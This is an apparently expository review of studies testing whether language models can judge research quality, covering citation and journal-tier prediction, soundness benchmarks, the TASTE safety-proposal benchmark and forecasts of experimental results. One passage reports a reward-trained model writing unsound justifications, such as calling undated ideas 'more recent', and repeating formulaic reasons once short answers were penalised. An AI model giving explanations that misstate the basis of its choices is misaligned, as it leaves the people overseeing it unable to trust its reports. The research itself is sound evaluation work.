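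A model might also remember which papers became famous. To check this, the team tested the 30-billion-parameter model on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, and training raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1%. On the 194 pairs published after the untrained model's release, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory of the papers cannot explain the gain. But the citation counts date from July 2026, less than 20 months after the oldest paper appeared, so the test measures early reception rather than the lasting impact that the definition refers to.

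Training also improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same computer scientist and on pairs about closely similar topics, so the model must have learned more than which authors and subjects attract citations. In one example, it preferred a paper on an optimisation algorithm to one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful longer in a field where data methods change quickly. Either an experienced researcher or someone who simply follows trends might give that reason. The skill carried over less well to biology, a field absent from training, where accuracy on 160 pairs rose from 65.0% to 70.6%.

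The team also trained an idea generator, Scientific Thinker, with Scientific Judge as the reward, so any flaws in Scientific Judge's judgments have much more influence.

### Harder tests of citation forecasting

*TastyBench*, an early-stage project on research taste in language models, found that leading models were quite bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations. It used 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. A language model summarized each paper's central idea in a paragraph, leaving out the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs. The team used their choices to rank the papers and compared this ranking with the papers' citations per month over 15 months.

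Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when they were told that fast citation was the only goal. Gemini's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results. The project's team concluded that the models did not have superhuman taste, and suspected that citation speed was a flawed measure of taste.

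*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could search a frozen collection of evidence without internet access. For most models the evidence stopped in January 2025, and the team recorded the outcomes that November. One task was to predict which of four papers from the same conference and year would gather the most citations. Searching the evidence improved accuracy on the citation tasks by about 10 percentage points, compared with 60 on questions about professors' future research, where an agent could read a professor's earlier papers and predict similar work.

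Conference awards were among the hardest outcomes to predict. The best model placed 33.6% of 122 papers in the correct one of four award tiers, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part of the problem was that agents often ran out of permitted steps before answering. Ye and colleagues also blame noise in the awards, which fits the NeurIPS committees' failure to agree on the best papers.

### Predicting the journal

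*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the publication decision as the outcome to avoid the drawbacks of citations. Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". The team turned recent articles into short pitches that kept the research question and theory but left out the methods, the results and all names. The judge had to say which tier of journal had published each article.

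Eleven leading AI models sorted 120 management pitches into four equal tiers with an average accuracy of 31.1%. The best scored 38.8%, and guessing would give 25%. Much of the error came from how the models used the scale. Six never chose the lowest tier. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, which limited its accuracy to about 38% however well it ranked them, because each tier held only a quarter of the pitches.

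People did little better. On average, 48 journal editors and editorial board members were right 36.2% of the time, and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers were right 31.7% of the time. Majority votes raised these figures to 41.6% and 40.8%, excluding ties. The editors agreed on exact tiers hardly more often than chance, but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better. Neither career stage nor confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted a judge's accuracy.

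The team then trained four models on 4,479 other management pitches labelled with their tiers. They scored between 55.0% and 59.2% on the same test. In the other seven fields, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy, which averaged 94.6% across the eight fields on the tenth of pitches where confidence was highest.

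The trained models clearly beat the editors at this task, but the comparison favoured the models. They were trained on thousands of pitches labelled with the correct tiers, while the editors applied their own standards and only about three experts rated each pitch. The tier also depends on methods and results that the pitch left out, so an editor could judge an idea correctly and still get the tier wrong because the study was badly done.

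The models may also have learned which topics and phrases go with which journals. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models, whose earlier training data presumably covered journal prestige, scored close to chance. This does not rule out the possibility, because information about a journal's prestige does not show which kinds of pitch it publishes. Other results suggest that much of what the models learned was specific to the field or the wording. Models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other fields. When the team cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, a small model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. A larger one fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had apparently learned something less tied to the wording.

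The standard also changes over time. One model scored 58.3% after training on recent publications, but 46.7% after training on publications from 2015 to 2020. Having learned the older standard, it called about 50% too many pitches exceptional.

### Judging a plan before the results

Reviewers also score specific qualities such as soundness, which has more to do with the design of experiments than with the choice of problem. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and reduced each to a proposal without results. They kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed and had given a clearly high or low score for soundness. They tested twelve AI models on identifying which proposals were sound.

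With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the unsound proposals but only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the stricter prompt.

The models distinguished sound proposals from unsound ones about equally well with either prompt. The average of the share of sound proposals approved and the share of unsound ones rejected was 58.9% with the ordinary prompt and 58.2% with the strict one, where guessing would give 50%. The change of wording mostly moved the threshold for approval. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 4.6 became considerably better balanced under the strict prompt.

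The ICLR reviewers had read complete papers, so their scores could reflect results that the models were not given. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models had. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. They can detect glaring faults, however. When the team inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

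### Matching what researchers do next

Another approach is to have the model write proposals and compare them with the papers that researchers later publish. Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They split each proposal, and each paper that people published in 2026, into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The score is the share of the human papers' parts that at least one similar proposal matched, with more weight on parts that human papers rarely have in common.

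The agents scored about 18% of the human level, but the human level is itself low. When the team compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way, the papers matched on only 10.5% to 13.9% of the weighted parts, because people in the same field mostly do different things. The human researchers also had information that the agents lacked, since a paper from August 2026 can respond to work from that spring.

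The agents matched people much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Memorizing the papers did not seem to help, since models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models that might have seen them. Much larger groups of agents did not close the gap.

An original idea should match no human paper, so a low score could in principle indicate good taste. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate AI proposals and human papers blind. They gave the worst ratings to the AI proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that most of these were weak rather than ahead of their time. However, the experts belong to the same communities that wrote the human papers, so they could share those communities' blind spots. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) sets a similar task over 624 periods and 52 topics,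 which makes its scores less dependent on what one field did in one year.

### One researcher's taste

Using any of these outcomes as a measure treats a community as having a single taste. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individual preferences instead. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals. The team trained the system on each researcher's first 15 comparisons and tested it on the other 10.

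The system rates every proposal on six qualities: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It starts with weights for general preferences, learned from a panel of AI judges that could see how the research had turned out. It then adjusts those weights to each researcher's choices and adds rules for exceptions. The final score was 0.693, where 1 would mean predicting every choice. Choices that researchers felt strongly about count for more in the score.

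The general weights alone scored 0.680. The difference amounts to about one of the 70 test comparisons, so the study is little evidence that the system learned anything about individuals. Putting a researcher's 15 choices into a prompt for GPT-5.5 scored only 0.479, but the two systems' scores aren't directly comparable. An answer counted only if it was right with the proposals in both orders. Fan and colleagues' system scores each proposal separately, so it picks the same one in either order and would score 0.5 by guessing. A prompted model's answer can change with the order, so guessing would score 0.25.

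The researchers differed from one another, even if the system barely captured those differences. Two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. One of them would be wrong under any single answer key, although both may have had good reasons.

### Why the results differ

AI models scored from barely above chance to nearly 90% on these tests. The table gives the conditions for some of the scores. "Trained" means trained on reception data of some kind.

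| Test | What the judge reads | Difference between the options | Guessing | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge, citations | Title, abstract and date | At least 32 citations and twofold | 25% | 70% (GPT-5.4: 82%) | 83% |
| Scientific Judge, ICLR review scores | Title and abstract | Top tenth against bottom tenth | 25% | 77% | 88% |
| Management journals, four tiers | Question and theory | Often one tier | 25% | 31% | 55–59% |
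| Management journals, pairs | Question and theory | At least one tier | 50% | 74–79% | 84% |
| SoundnessBench, ordinary prompt | Proposal without results | Clearly high or clearly low score | 50% | 59% | – |

An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so a model that picks out well-received papers from their abstracts may be recognising success after the fact. Scientific Judge was given abstracts, which could show that a method had worked. The models in TastyBench and SoundnessBench had to judge the idea or the plan alone, which is much more like choosing a project.

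The gap between the options can change a judge's accuracy even more. Suppose a judge's impressions have a correlation of 0.5 with reviewers' scores, and both follow a bell curve. The judge would pick the higher-scoring paper in 67% of random pairs, but in about 92% of pairs that set a paper from the top tenth against one from the bottom tenth. Wide gaps also make the reviewers' ranking more reliable, because a different set of reviewers would probably put such papers in the same order. The 88% on ICLR scores comes from pairs of this kind, so it does not conflict with the committees' frequent disagreements about ordinary submissions. A researcher choosing between two decent projects has a harder task, because the gap between them is narrow.

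Training on the right kind of label teaches a model where a community sets its thresholds for quality. On the four-tier test in management, training lifted GPT-4.1 from about chance to 55.0%. When Gong and colleagues showed it two pitches at a time and asked which was better, the untrained version was already right 76.0% of the time and the trained one 84.3%. Since the model could already rank the pitches fairly well, most of its gain on the four-tier test came from learning the boundaries between tiers. Some of the learning also carries over from one kind of verdict to another. Scientific Judge never trained on review scores, but training on citations improved its accuracy on the ICLR pairs by almost 12 points.

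## Predicting which safety research proposals experts prefer

Conferences and journals already judge papers, so a forecaster's predictions can be checked against their decisions. A proposal that nobody has carried out has no such record. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, running the experiments shows who chose well, but much AI safety research concerns the risks of future systems, which nobody can run yet. The remaining option is to ask experienced researchers which of two proposals they prefer, and to score a judge by how often it predicts their answer.

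*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests predictions of which safety research proposals experts prefer. The score is pairwise accuracy, the share of proposal pairs for which the prediction matches the considered preference of researchers in the field. This preference is a weaker checkable proxy than a replication result, because later events may never show whether the experts were right.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

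The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team began with 93 projects that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship, and had the model work out what question might have led to each. One question was why defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) do well on benchmarks but fail in use. The model drafted 80 proposals for each of the final 45 questions, and a mostly automated selection kept three per question, partly by favouring those most similar to the human projects. This left 135 proposals of about 200 to 250 words each.

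Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1, typical of a language model, to 5, worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. For each question, four of them first scored the three proposals individually and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, much as in the IDEA protocol. Because the pairs talked separately, each could serve as a check on the other.

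The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair. The number of comparisons, excluding ties, is in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

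Experienced researchers reading alone agreed 53% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. Baig and colleagues credit the rise to 68% to discussion combined with the confidence filter. Without the filter, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among confident judgments it rose from 59% to 68%, but chance could easily produce a rise that large with so few comparisons, and the team built its benchmark from the set of judgments with the highest agreement. Pooling the two partners' opinions without conversation, by averaging their first scores, produced only 57% agreement. This is some further evidence that talking helped.

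The next filter required a gap of at least two points between the two scores. Among confident judgments made after discussion, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question, but left only 18 comparisons. The team also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave it many more pairs, and the filter raised agreement on those pairs from 64% to 79%. At this point 166 pairs remained, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

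To estimate how well a person would do on these 92 proposal pairs, the team needed scores from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion behind the label. Often no such researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal at random from the other discussion pair and checked whether the two scores put the proposals in the same order as the label. The order matched for 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. Baig and colleagues report 83% using only pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were just 50 of these. When the team randomly varied which pairs the cap removed, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

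### Why experienced researchers disagree

The team recorded the discussions and used Anthropic's model Fable 5 to summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by cause. The largest group, 23%, arose because the researchers had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty. One of the two had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, and one did not know about relevant earlier work in 9%. Both found the text confusing in 6%, and in 5% they disagreed about how fully a proposal had to answer its question. The rest had other causes.

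Misreadings, confusing text and gaps in knowledge make up about a third of the total, and more time or clearer writing should reduce them. Experiments could in principle settle the empirical disagreements, but not disagreements about how much novelty should count against feasibility. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple check of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, because it was the natural first step. The other researcher found the idea too obvious and preferred a different one. Each understood the other's reasons, and their rankings hardly changed. A benchmark with one correct answer per pair has to count one of them as mistaken.

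A small trial in December 2025 shows how much experts can disagree. The team had spent months thinking about proposal quality. They generated 40 proposals with a different system and entered the two they thought best in a real selection meeting for the fellowship, without saying that an AI had written them. Their colleagues there didn't notice, and ranked one proposal 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals are only weak evidence of how common such disagreement is.

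### How well AI models match the experts

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, each at its highest available reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. The models read the same instructions as the researchers and predicted which of two proposals a particular anonymous researcher had scored higher, so guessing would score 50%. The team showed the models each pair in both orders, with and without the questions that had prompted the proposals, and averaged the resulting probabilities into one prediction.

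Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 with 58%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tasks, scored 51% and 48%.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points. Fable 5's score is thus about two standard errors above chance, which would be modest evidence of skill if it were the only model tested. But if 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time. The 19 scores have an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The true uncertainty in each score is larger than 5.2 points, because the same proposals recur in many pairs and misjudging one proposal can make a model get up to ten pairs wrong. A benchmark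 as large as the 1,099 proposals that Ho and colleagues collected would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Newer models were not reliably better than older ones. Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July 2026 scored 48% each. On 92 pairs, guessing could produce a score as low as about 40%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% does not show that its taste is the opposite of the experts'.

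Small changes in the set-up moved scores by as much as the differences between models, so ranking models by their TASTE scores would mean very little. When the team asked for the model's own preference instead of a prediction about a researcher, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and the small, older Haiku 4.5 rose from 56% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Without the researchers' instructions, Fable 5 scored 46%.

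The best evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that its accuracy rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. It rose by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when the model scored each proposal without seeing the other. No other model improved in both formats. But both tests use the same 92 pairs, so their results aren't independent.

Models also made errors unrelated to research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probability given by Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the worst case, by 25 points on average. Much of this was general inconsistency, since repeating the question in the same order changed Qwen's answer by 16 points. For Fable 5, both figures were 4 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the team had averaged each model's answers over the two orders.

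The models' other error was paying too much attention to the question. The instructions told judges to concentrate on the quality of the ideas, because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written reasons rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points, or about three pairs. Baig and colleagues take the 69% as a sign that future models could close the gap with people. The figure is encouraging, but it covers only the pairs on which Fable 5 did better, in a split made after the fact, and it fell to 61%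 when the questions were hidden.

A further analysis suggests that some models gave too little weight to useful information. The team asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their answers on importance, which were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. Their answers on novelty had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' choices but almost none with the models' own preferences. These models could apparently recognise novel proposals fairly well but did not tend to prefer them. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the researchers also disagreed about how to weigh these criteria.

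### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Even a perfect judge would not score 100% on TASTE, because some of the labels are presumably wrong. The 77% agreement gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose that each pair has a better proposal, and that the label and the held-out researchers' scores each identify it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

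a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

The solution above one half is a = 0.87. A judge who always picked the better proposal would match only 87% of the labels, because the other 13% are wrong. These label errors pull every score towards 50%. A judge who picked the better proposal 64% of the time would match the labels in 0.64 × 0.87 + 0.36 × 0.13 = 60% of pairs, which is Fable 5's score. On these assumptions, the 17-point gap between the scores of Fable 5 and the researchers corresponds to a gap of about 23 points in how often they pick the better proposal.

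The researchers' first impressions agreed 53% of the time, which by the same formula implies that each researcher was right about 62% of the time. That figure covers all the pairs, including the many close ones that the benchmark leaves out, so it cannot be compared directly with Fable 5's 64%.

The ceiling would change if these assumptions were wrong. Labels came only from researchers who reported strong confidence, while the held-out researchers could have any level of confidence, so the labels may be more reliable. If labels were right 95% of the time and held-out researchers 80% of the time, they would still agree 77% of the time, but a perfect judge could score 95%. Shared mistakes would lower the ceiling, because agreement would overstate how often the labels are right. As with surrogate scores, a judge who avoided a mistake that most researchers made would lose points for it.

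A judge could also score above the ceiling by learning the labelers' habits, including their errors. Only six of the ten researchers supplied labels. One supplied 38 of the 92 and another supplied 27, so about 70% of the answer key reflects two people's preferences. When the team gave models examples of past scores and comments, the models often wrote that a particular researcher marked down work based on synthetic data or liked concrete security measurements. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66% with the examples, while Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. Baig and colleagues left the examples out of the main test because the examples seemed to encourage crude rules like these instead of better judgment.

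The labels on 16 of the 92 pairs are also open to doubt, because most of the held-out comparisons went against them. If these labels are wrong more often than those on the 63 pairs where most comparisons supported the label, a good judge should match them less often. Fable 5 matched 56% of the 16 and 64% of the 63. That difference is in the expected direction but amounts to about one pair. Kimi K3 matched about the same share of both groups.

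### Is the comparison with people fair?

One objection is that the researchers discussed the proposals and the models did not. Researchers agreed clearly more often than chance only after talking, so the 77% figure is for people who had help. The TASTE team replied that varying the models' reasoning effort is a more principled test than having them imitate a conversation, because a capable reasoning model should make better use of extra thinking. The team accepted that it would be more exact to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, but considered this qualification minor because only two people discussed each label, for less than an hour. The qualification matters more if the question is whether a model could replace a single colleague's opinion. For that question, the relevant human baseline would be how often a researcher's first, private scores match the final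 labels.

Another objection is that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes alone on five questions, or about ten minutes per proposal, and then an hour in discussion. The models judged only the text they were given, without looking up earlier work. Both could miss things that a mentor would find in an afternoon. The team ran into a similar problem in another round, when it asked researchers to compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time. The team concluded that reviewers would have needed discussion and more time to give useful answers.

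The filters also make the benchmark easier than real decisions. A fellowship that receives 74 proposals can easily reject the worst, but then has to choose among many of similar quality. TASTE leaves out these close calls because it requires a gap of two points and strong confidence. Very good work is rare in it too, as only two of the 50 proposals had a score of 5 from the researcher whose label the benchmark uses. Baig and colleagues defend this selection by arguing that a test needs answers people agree on. That is reasonable, and the selection makes the models' poor scores more striking because they failed on pairs that researchers found clear. But it also means 77% overstates how often two researchers would agree about an ordinary choice between projects.

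The 17-point gap between people and models is uncertain. It is about two and a half standard errors, but four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs. On the other 52 pairs, the researchers' figure falls to about 70% and Fable 5's rises to 62%. With so few pairs, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance.

### Mentors and doctoral students as judges

A fellowship can use a test of research taste to choose people as well as projects. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, gave such a test to applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. Applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction, known as the nanobot scenario, and received a score and a grade. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores with whether a mentor then put the applicant on a ranked list of candidates.

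Among the 393 applicants who took the test, it predicted the mentors' choices with an AUC of 0.634 (margin of error about 0.06). Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants whose test exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose test fell below them. AI graders had also scored the applications for research experience, technical skill and soft skills, and a composite of those scores did about as well, with an AUC of 0.624. The test and composite scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so using both should predict the mentors' choices better than using either alone.

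Agreement with mentors' lists is imperfect evidence that the exercise measures taste. Mentors also care about coding ability and an applicant's fit with their project, which limits how well any measure of taste could predict their lists. Some of the agreement may also come from mentors relying on the test. MATS says mentors disregarded the high scores of applicants who had misused AI tools, which implies that they could see the results. The 24 applicants flagged for cheating averaged 64 points, as many as the top grade, and mentors ranked only three of them. MATS kept them in the analysis, which lowers the AUC. The test was optional for each mentor's group, and MATS thinks this makes its results look better than they would across all applicants.

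In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had experts judge political science proposals written by AI models. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, therefore tests whether models can produce good research ideas, not whether they can recognise them. Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic each read summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder and wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They chose which design would answer its question more convincingly and, separately, which study would teach more about something important if the answers were not already known.

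GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released in 2026 won more often than they lost. The early models compared states that adopted a policy with states that did not, while the newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history creates comparable groups. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for such designs have risen since, so the models might not beat a design Snyder wrote today.

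The models lost mostly on the importance of their questions. Hall and Myers hesitate to call this a failure of taste because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They suggest that the quality of a question in their field may have no objective meaning, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it.

The graders' overall preference for Snyder's questions could be real despite their low agreement. If each grader independently chose Snyder's question 65% of the time, two graders would agree on only 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of pairs, which is hard to tell from chance in a small study. If the graders had been purely guessing, they would have chosen the models' questions half the time. But their preference may reflect something other than the questions' importance. Snyder's papers had already succeeded, and their influence may have helped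 shape the doctoral candidates' idea of an important question, even though Hall and Myers chose graders who did not know Snyder's work well.

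## Predicting experimental results before the experiment is run

In this kind of test, a forecaster reads a description of two competing ideas, or of one planned experiment, and predicts the result. Running the experiment then shows whether the forecast was right. Unlike replication forecasters, who know what the original study found and how strong its evidence was, these forecasters have only the description, much like a researcher deciding what to try next.

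### Choosing between two AI methods

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model. Both methods in a pair come from the same paper, because results from different papers may reflect different data or settings. Each pair has at least three benchmarks from the paper, and the right answer is the method that won on most of them. An AI model wrote the descriptions of the methods, with instructions to leave out the results. Sixteen students then checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers. Over four rounds, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

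In the forecasting system, a search agent first finds related papers from before June 2024, reads them in full and summarises what bears on the comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, then picks a winner. As in Trehan and Chopra's test, an answer counts only if it is right whichever way round the pair is shown. The system was right on 77% of the test pairs, while GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning scored about 52%. Fine-tuning on the bare answers worked much better than fine-tuning on reasoning that the model had written itself, which gave 48% accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was poor because the model was so bad at the task before fine-tuning.

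Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, as a human baseline. Each of the five topics had five researchers who knew it well. They judged 45 pairs in all and spent an average of nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). The difference is seven pairs, which Wen and colleagues call a large margin, but the standard error of a score on 45 pairs is about 7.5 percentage points. The system had also learned from 6,000 answers, while the researchers got no practice with feedback. However, the researchers saw each pair only once, while the system had to be right in both orders.

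The human score was no better than guessing, which is more surprising than the gap. On average, a researcher's answer matched the majority's 75.1% of the time. This is somewhat more agreement than chance would explain, since five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time because each person's vote counts towards it. Wen and colleagues found that people often wrongly favoured ideas with complicated mathematics. Keeping only the best researcher on each topic raised the human score to 60.0%, but the best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs would average about 69%, so the increase is not evidence of skill.

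A model can also learn to score well without judging the ideas. A paper's new method usually beats the older ones it is compared with, so the model could simply recognise and pick the newer one. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues removed the dates and took the descriptions of older methods from the papers that introduced them, so that old and new methods would be described in equal detail. The system was about as accurate on pairs that the older method had won as on pairs that the newer one had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea also had little effect, but the system slightly favoured longer descriptions.

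Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts they had not thought of by having a language model suggest 500 ways in which the system's preferred ideas differed from the others. They kept 289 that split the test set reasonably evenly. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the winner had more of the feature in question and 68.5% on pairs where it had less. For example, the system favoured complex and specialised ideas, but it was still right more than 60% of the time when the less complex or less specialised idea won. Some of these features may make a method better, so a difference in accuracy does not prove that the system was using a shortcut, though Wen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

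They also tested the system on ideas that had never appeared online, from a project in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Half of the ideas came from an AI system and half from human experts. The system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat a standard method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The base rate also matters, because if 21 of the new ideas had failed, always predicting that the standard method would win would have scored the same.

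### Why a two-way choice can score below 50%

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. The winner of each pair is the method that scored higher on one benchmark, rather than the one with more wins across several. They trained small models with 8 billion parameters to pick the winner, using most of the pairs, and tested them on 869 others.

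One untrained model scored 30% when choosing between two ideas. Scores can fall below 50% because an answer counts only if the model picks the right idea in both orders. Under this rule, tossing a coin each time scores 25%, always picking the first idea scores zero, and guessing once and keeping that guess in both orders scores 50%. Scores between 25% and 50% can therefore come from guessing with varying consistency.

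The same ambiguity affects GPT-4.1's 52% score before training, which Wen and colleagues describe as random guessing. That description is right if the model always gave the same answer in both orders. If it did so on only 75% of pairs, it was right on about 69% of those, which would show real skill, and its inconsistency on the other pairs lowered the score to 52%.

The table gives several models' accuracy on three sets of pairs, with each pair scored in both orders. The pairs from other fields cover subjects such as speech synthesis and molecular properties.

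| Model | Language leaderboards | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to answer directly | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to give reasons | 71% | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61% | 46% | – |
| GPT-4.1, trained by Wen and colleagues | – | – | 77% |

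After training, a small model predicted results on language leaderboards much better than the far larger GPT-5. In other fields, the trained models and GPT-5 performed about equally well. Much of what the small model learned was therefore specific to language benchmarks, although some of it transferred to Wen and colleagues' pairs, which it had not trained on.

GPT-5 also did no better when the gap between two methods was wide. It scored 62% on the closest pairs and 56% on the most lopsided ones, while the model that answered directly rose from 71% to 85%. A judge who can tell good methods from bad should find lopsided pairs easier. But the most lopsided group had only 91 pairs, so GPT-5's decline could be due to chance.

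Mule and colleagues hoped that the written reasons would show people why a model favoured an idea. The version in the table, which did best outside its training field, increasingly wrote very little. It often justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", though the descriptions had no dates. Another version stopped giving reasons, and when the team penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Training had rewarded the right choice and the right format, and a model can produce both without a sound explanation.

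### Treatment effects in social science

Social scientists have collected forecasts from people for longer. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post short surveys about studies whose results are not yet public. Forecasters usually predict a treatment effect, which is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome. In one five-minute survey, researchers asked how a tax exemption on food in Papua New Guinea would affect prices.

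*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effect sizes, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, although expertise in the study's own field did not help. People who were more confident were less accurate. Accuracy carried over from one study to another, and a small group did consistently well. Forecasting skill therefore seems to be a real trait that a platform can measure, but academic credentials and confidence are poor indicators of it.

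The value of expertise also depends on how forecasts are scored. In an earlier study of forecasts of experimental results, DellaVigna and Pope found that experts as a group did better than non-experts, but did not rank the treatments better. A forecaster who knows roughly how large effects tend to be will make better numerical forecasts, even without being able to tell which treatment will work best. Choosing what to study depends more on the ranking.

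For *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) gathered 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer after seeing each version of the material, and used the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects was 0.85.

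GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, which a correlation does not penalise. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is double the actual effect. Accuracy was lower on a further 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome, but it was still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. Pooled forecasts are hard to match because pooling cancels many individual errors. But the method requires a good model of how people answer surveys, and a program could have one without being able to judge which surveys are worth running.

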